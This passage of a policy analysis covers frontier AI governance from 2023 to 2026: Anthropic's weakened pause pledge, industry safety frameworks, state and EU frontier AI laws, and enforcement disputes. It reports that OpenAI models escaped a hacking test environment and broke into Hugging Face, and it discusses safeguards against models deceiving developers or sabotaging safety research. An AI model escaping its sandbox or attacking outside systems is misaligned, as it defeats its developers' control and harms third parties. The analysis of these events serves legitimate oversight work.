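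Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, comes closer to Anthropic's two limits. It would ban killing by autonomous weapons without human authorisation, mass domestic surveillance with AI, and the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions. However, Fleetwood (2026) points out in *New Bill Opens Door for Killer AI Weapons* that the defence secretary could waive the limit on autonomous weapons for a year at a time in "extraordinary circumstances" and notify Congress afterwards. The secretary would have to certify that the system made no more errors than human operators. Fleetwood, who is hostile to the bill, exaggerates in suggesting that it would newly permit such weapons, since current law already allows them. But the waiver would still leave the final decision with the official whom the ban is meant to restrain. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would go further on nuclear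 weapons by banning the use of AI to target them.

Beyer also sponsors the SAFE AI Act, a broader bill on frontier AI. The 19 November announcement of its outline lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but no limits on military use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft as concerning how companies develop, test and release models. Such rules would not settle whether the Pentagon may use an approved model in an autonomous weapon.

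Negotiators were still working on the final defence bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, and could change or drop the Senate committee's provisions before it passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Democrats, who introduced most of the proposed limits, will control both chambers from January. The Pentagon is already planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo published on 3 December sets milestones for establishing it under a four-star officer by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

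## 2023–2026: the promise to pause AI development, and its withdrawal

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic voluntarily withdrew a pledge to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Its published reasons concerned competition, slow governments and the difficulty of telling how dangerous a model is. Three days later, the Trump administration moved against the company for keeping its narrower limits on military use, but the published reasons for withdrawing the pledge did not mention the Pentagon.

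### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other frontier developer had a safety framework. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a defined level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet say what models several generations away would need.

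PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards are not ready in time.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had hoped other companies would copy the policy and governments would help with the later-level safeguards that no single company could provide. The first hope largely came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and lawmakers later drew on such frameworks when they wrote the first statutes on frontier AI.

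### How the exception grew

Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. In October 2024, version 2 changed this exception to cover competitors. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

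In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote. Many people thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

The company loosened some smaller requirements too. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls from the first year, including a round of tests it finished three days late. It judged that none had made its models meaningfully less safe. Version 2 extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and let staff argue that a model was well below a threshold instead of relying on tests specified in advance. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first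 activated ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, arguing, for example, that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of users and that few employees would be able to steal a model. It also added new thresholds in this period. But a company that can adjust a requirement shortly before it becomes difficult to meet will rarely have to break it.

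By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

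### Version 3.0 and its successors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and maintaining a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. At higher thresholds, developers should make a strong argument that their models will not cause a catastrophe, which would probably require enough security to stop state-backed attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic had previously presented some of these measures as its own commitments.

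| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | Anthropic may loosen its limits in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise | Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals are demonstrably safer |
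| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause | As in 3.0 |

The promise to delay therefore still applies in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In that case, Anthropic must delay until it matches them.

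Suppose five such competitors each have an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting that standard. All five will meet it about 33 per cent of the time, and at least one will fall short the other 67 per cent. Version 2 would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards in roughly the 67 per cent of cases where a rival fell short, while Version 3.0 requires it to match its rivals in the 33 per cent where none does. The two conditions are nearly opposite, but the default has changed. Anthropic used to hold back unless it invoked an exception, and now it can go ahead unless it finds that everyone else is safe. If every developer adopted these terms and none had a clear lead, each could wait for the others indefinitely.

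Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even outside the two situations, which leaves the decision entirely to the company. The threshold for new biological weapons has also changed. In February it covered AI that could significantly help a team with expert backing. It now covers AI that could replace the world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, which is harder for a model to do. But the weapon now has to be only comparable to COVID-19, not far worse, to count.

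### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but the evidence left its own staff unsure and was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.

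Second, governments had moved slowly, and US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, Anthropic thought that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

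These reasons are better arguments against Anthropic's expectations in 2023 than against a pause. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is at least as good a reason to wait as to continue, and the company had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. To justify continuing, Anthropic must also argue that pausing while others continued would make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

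This is the real problem that a company faces in the prisoner's dilemma when it alone holds back. But it depends on how much safety research the company would lose during a pause and whether its rivals would continue. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the promise before finding out whether a pause would have led anyone else to stop.

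### Honesty or a broken promise

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which Anthropic believed would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its models added. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and disclose more about its risks, which they considered the best option.

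They also describe a problem that Anthropic itself had raised. A company has a reason not to declare that a threshold has been crossed if doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The calculation resembles the one for fines. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $1 billion, and outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering that it kept quiet. Exposure would have to cost the developer at least $10 billion to remove the financial incentive to stay quiet. Removing the pause weakens that incentive, but it also means that an honest declaration achieves less.

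Williams and Freund argued that a company that breaks a pause pledge attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a report that admits to a high risk while defending a release probably will not. They worried that other developers could cite Anthropic's example when weakening their own promises without matching its disclosures. They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. In their view, it could have made firmer promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff, without giving up much. They added that if no company can act alone, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation.

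Others were angrier, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argued that it had still broken promises people had relied on. In a follow-up post, he read version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

Whether this was a breach depends partly on what people thought Anthropic had promised. The text had always allowed for exceptions, and Anthropic announced the new terms openly. But the competitor clause did not require Anthropic to abolish the pledge, and the company had benefited from being seen as bound by it. The rewrite counts as erosion either way. Its most lasting harm may be to later agreements, because a company willing to hold back if its rivals do must be able to believe their promises.

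### Retreat at four companies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported in its AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause development unilaterally. Two years earlier, all four had signed the Seoul pledge, which contained a separate promise to pause.

OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, allows the company to adjust requirements in response to competitors' actions. OpenAI's leaders can also override its internal Safety Advisory Group. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The index could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. The same reviewer thought Meta had also backslid on its pledge. Meta's framework gives its board no power over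 deployment. The reviewer's judgements are brief, and the one on Meta is the least specific.

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, assigned the grades using evidence the institute collected up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- |
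| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but the company's score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ represents. The lowest scores partly reflect a lack of published information. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework to grade, and the reviewers relied mainly on public documents, so they could not always distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. The reviewers could also choose how to weight the indicators within each area.

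The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One of its indicators gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Readers who oppose a pause may reasonably discount the overall grades. But the finding about Anthropic's pledge does not depend on the institute's opinions, because the company's own documents confirm it.

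The reviewers also found that companies rarely stated their thresholds as measurable quantities, a criticism similar to one Stelling and colleagues made in 2025. The institute took its criteria for frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings, but left the grading to its panel. Because two separate exercises reached similar conclusions, the low grades are less likely to reflect only one panel's strictness.

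### A threshold crossed

Anthropic's rewritten policy soon faced a test. One of its remaining thresholds concerns AI that greatly accelerates AI research. A company can cross it even if no single model replaces its researchers, provided that the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Twice the normal rate means two years of normal progress in one, so if the effective scale of models normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

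Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. It gave METR access to its private data, and METR disagreed about how close the call was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, concluded in early November that it had.

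On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the earlier policy, if Anthropic had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, it would have had to pause or use the competitor clause. Under the new policy, it is supposed to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour, and publish the results for outside review. Security against state-backed attackers remains a recommendation to the industry.

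Anthropic declared the threshold crossed before its current models had crossed it, which seems to support the argument that companies are more honest about thresholds when crossing them has lighter consequences. But securities law may explain this candour as well as the new policy does. Anthropic made the declaration in a share prospectus, where concealing a serious risk can bring legal liability, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

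Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

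A delay of at least six weeks is substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. It is good evidence that a company may hold back without having promised to. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, so rivals and governments cannot plan around it as they could around a pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the industry needs to slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed some form of joint pause by the summer, though none of the three companies offered to stop first.

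### Why the pledge failed and the reports survived

Most of the conditions that had helped other groups keep their norms were missing. The leading developers were few, but some had never published a framework, and Anthropic could not assume that they would respect its thresholds. No regulator could shut down a company that exceeded those thresholds, the way the NRC could shut down a nuclear plant. Each leading developer could also rewrite its own policy without asking the others.

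The penalties were weak as well. Anthropic received bad publicity and lost the trust of some supporters, but its valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November, before falling to around $1.3 trillion. Withdrawing the pledge did not shut the company out of the market, though investors were valuing the whole business, so the valuation does not show what they thought of the pledge.

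A catastrophe would hurt every AI developer, as a reactor accident would hurt every nuclear operator. But the shared danger did less to discourage defection in AI than in nuclear power, because Anthropic believed its own restraint would not prevent a catastrophe if others continued. The prospect of AI that speeds up AI research also makes a developer more likely to think it is in the last round of the contest.

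Monitoring was the condition that improved most. Outsiders can now read Anthropic's reasons for continuing, and the policy requires full outside review if a report on highly capable models leaves out too much for readers to judge it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would damage the company commercially and help other developers go faster. His second point is fair, but the redactions leave the public relying on an evaluator whose evidence it cannot see. Inside the company, version 3.4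 of the policy narrowed access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

Anthropic kept the parts of the policy that it could sustain regardless of what its rivals did. These included the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had already built at what it considered a reasonable cost. It has also made progress on its roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, though Anthropic graded this result itself.

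Risk Reports take some staff time and may embarrass the company, but they do not oblige it to stop selling anything. Unlike the pause pledge, they also have a legal counterpart. Williams and Freund note that much of the reports' content appears to match what developers are expected to disclose under California's new law and the EU's code of practice.

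## 2024–2026: the first laws for frontier AI

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier AI in 2024, when safety frameworks were still new and entirely voluntary. Its bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the governor vetoed it. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then mainly require developers to publish and follow their own safety rules. The European Union also relies on companies' own frameworks, but specifies more of their content.

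### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, let the state attorney general see an unredacted copy, report incidents within 72 hours, and be able to shut a model down completely. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, including mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

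The bill would have put duties on auditors and operators of large computing clusters as well as developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Cluster operators would have had to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

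AI companies strongly opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". That argument cannot fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed a law with the same computing threshold, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the new law omitted the bill's release ban, shutdown requirement and duties for computing companies.

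People began discussing the veto again after July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and obliged companies to take extra measures against such incidents. The bill's release ban would probably not have helped, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the attack began in a test. Calvin's argument is stronger for audits, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed the flaws in OpenAI's test environment.

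### Three states and the EU

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and only five legislators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

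The three states use nearly identical definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that makes such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

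The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its main safety duties, and the EU's AI Office can extend these duties to smaller models. Companies with covered models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act describes these duties only in broad terms, so a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that do not sign the code must show compliance with the Act in another way.

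The state columns below follow the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU column combines the AI Act with its code of practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
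|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Developers of models from 10²⁵ operations, or of models the AI Office designates |
| What they must publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Code: summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to limit risk |
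| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audits | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Every year | Code: outside evaluation of models, with two exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through a separate EU directive |
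| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | State attorney general, with the state emergency management agency | AI Office |
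| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

All three states also require large developers to send officials a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally. A developer may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it, and a law that applied only to released models would not cover that period.

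It is uncertain how many companies the state laws cover. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. But these are outsiders' estimates, and a developer that refines an older model may cross the legal threshold without announcing it. Developers know how much computation they have used, and OpenAI has publicly accepted that SB 53 applies to it.

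### What the bills lost on the way

Both earlier laws were stricter as drafts. At one point, SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, applied its main duties to developers with at least $100 million in revenue, and let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators removed or relaxed all three provisions in response to opponents. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, New York's original bill required outside audits, protected whistleblowers, and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

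In exchange, New York gained a new office that can write regulations. Large developers must register with it and pay its costs. RAISE therefore delegates more authority, in Abbott and colleagues' sense, than SB 53, under which California's emergency services office mainly collects and reviews reports. An agency that can write rules can also make a vague duty more precise without waiting for the legislature.

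Illinois kept the audits that the other two states had dropped. Like California's SB 53, its law also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and then send them monthly updates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites this requirement as a reason that Illinois protects whistleblowers better than California does. California's protection is arguably stronger, because an employee who shows that a report contributed to a dismissal can shift the burden of proof to the employer. In both states these protections cover only people whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem in somebody else's project has to rely on general whistleblower law.

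### Turning a promise into a duty

The three state laws work the same way. A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies once a model crosses them, and how it secures unreleased model weights. It must then follow that framework, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty if it does not. A developer that broke a framework published under the Seoul pledge risked bad publicity, but breaking the same document can now be illegal.

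Under these laws, developers still write their own safety rules. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. The final text requires each developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York's law requires the description to be "in detail", which may prevent the emptiest answers but does not require any particular safeguard.

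This arrangement spared legislators from deciding which tests or safeguards a fast-changing technology needs, and companies could not complain that the law demanded the impossible. But it also gives a careful developer a reason to promise less than it intends to do.

Suppose a developer thinks it has a one-in-five chance of missing one of its own testing deadlines in a given year, and that the state would discover and prove the breach half the time. At California's maximum penalty, including the deadline in its framework adds an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000 a year. Leaving it out adds no cost. If the legislature raised the maximum to $100 million, the expected cost would rise to $10 million a year. The larger fine would give the developer a much stronger reason to meet a deadline it had promised, but would also make it much less willing to promise one. It would not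 discourage promises in this way if the law itself set the deadline.

This incentive is probably weak under the current penalties. A $100,000 penalty hardly matters to a company with $500 million in revenue, and a firm promise may win it more than that in business from cautious customers. Lawyers are likely to worry more about the publicity of a state lawsuit and the private claims that might follow. The incentive still matters because the natural response to weak enforcement is to raise the fines, which would strengthen it.

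The statutes make it harder for developers to back out of their commitments quietly. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. Anthropic published a long explanation when it withdrew its pause pledge, so a duty to explain would not have stopped it. The 30-day period may also let a developer weaken a rule, release a model under the new version, and publish the change afterwards, though a court could decide that the published framework applies until a new one replaces it.

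### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law. There is a reasonable case for separating legal commitments from voluntary ones, because a company can then set ambitious goals without risking a penalty whenever it misses one. If every published goal were enforceable, developers would probably publish fewer.

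The drawback is that the company chooses which of its promises the attorney general can most easily enforce. It can revise its voluntary policy without changing the document it offers regulators, even when the public pays far more attention to the policy.

The separation may not be complete, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and a court could conclude that the Responsible Scaling Policy also fits. The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how they manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore abandon a voluntary safeguard, but it could not safely claim to be still applying it. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

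### What the EU code fixes in advance

The EU code limits the incentive to promise less by specifying more of what a framework must contain, so a signatory cannot avoid the code's duties by writing a shorter one. Signatories must consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen.

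The code also requires outsiders to evaluate models, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. This requirement was one of the most disputed parts of the code. Companies objected that it went beyond the Act, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group drafting the code's technical safeguards, insisted that developers should not "grade their own homework". Both exceptions leave some judgement to the company, but it must give a regulator its reasons for using them.

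The code lets signatories define the acceptable level of risk themselves, though they must explain it to the AI Office and must not go ahead with a model if they find its risks unacceptable. This prevents them from leaving whole subjects out of their frameworks, but not from setting a generous threshold. The AI Office may constrain the threshold because it can judge it against the duties in the Act, whereas California's attorney general can mainly ask whether a developer followed its own framework. Companies can also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025.

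From 2028, Illinois will instead require an independent auditor to check each year whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, including its own framework. The auditor sees unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the developer, and may not be paid according to the result. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report.

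These audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework, but auditors do not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. The chemical industry's certificates had a similar weakness. Illinois auditors will at least have to describe material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the developer must publish the findings.

### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

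An early test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

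OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests had not found such autonomy, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

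The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Calvin also thought the documents were clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow or update its plan.

OpenAI's defence would be more convincing if it had published its narrower reading before it had a model whose compliance depended on it. A developer that explains its rule in the document that announces the model is still interpreting its own promise, much as OpenAI did in 2025 when it decided that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". But a court can now overrule the company. Honest confusion might also be a weaker defence than it seems, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements about compliance, not the separate duty to comply.

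No court has considered the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considered the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He summarized its requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

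### The Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious, but SB 53 does not clearly cover it. OpenAI had told the models to hack within a test, not to leave the test environment or attack another company, as KQED explains. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". A stolen or uncontrolled model counts only if somebody is injured or killed, and a cyberattack counts if it causes catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The attack does not seem to have met either condition. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count without causing injury, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit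 the deception. It is debatable whether a hacking test falls within that exception, since OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack and not their willingness to escape. Under the EU code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report within five days.

State officials turned to older laws. The Iowa Attorney General led 15 states in demanding information from OpenAI, citing possible violations of consumer protection and privacy laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. It soon extended to other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An official told Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers.

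On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the legal basis as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

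The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. The suit also asks the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its test environments, which could matter much more than the money. SB 53 provides for fines against developers that break its safety rules but does not expressly let the attorney general seek such an order.

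If the suit succeeds, California will have gained more control over testing from general law than from its frontier AI law, which would support the argument that AI-specific statutes are less necessary than their supporters claim. But Bonta learned of the attack because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it, and a general duty not to endanger the public is less useful when nobody outside a company knows what it has done.

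No fine under SB 53 has become public, but this does not prove that developers are complying or that California is ignoring violations. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency services office need not publish anonymised summaries until January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint, for example, came from outsiders comparing two public documents. They could not have done this for a safeguard that OpenAI described only internally.

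### The FRONTIER Act

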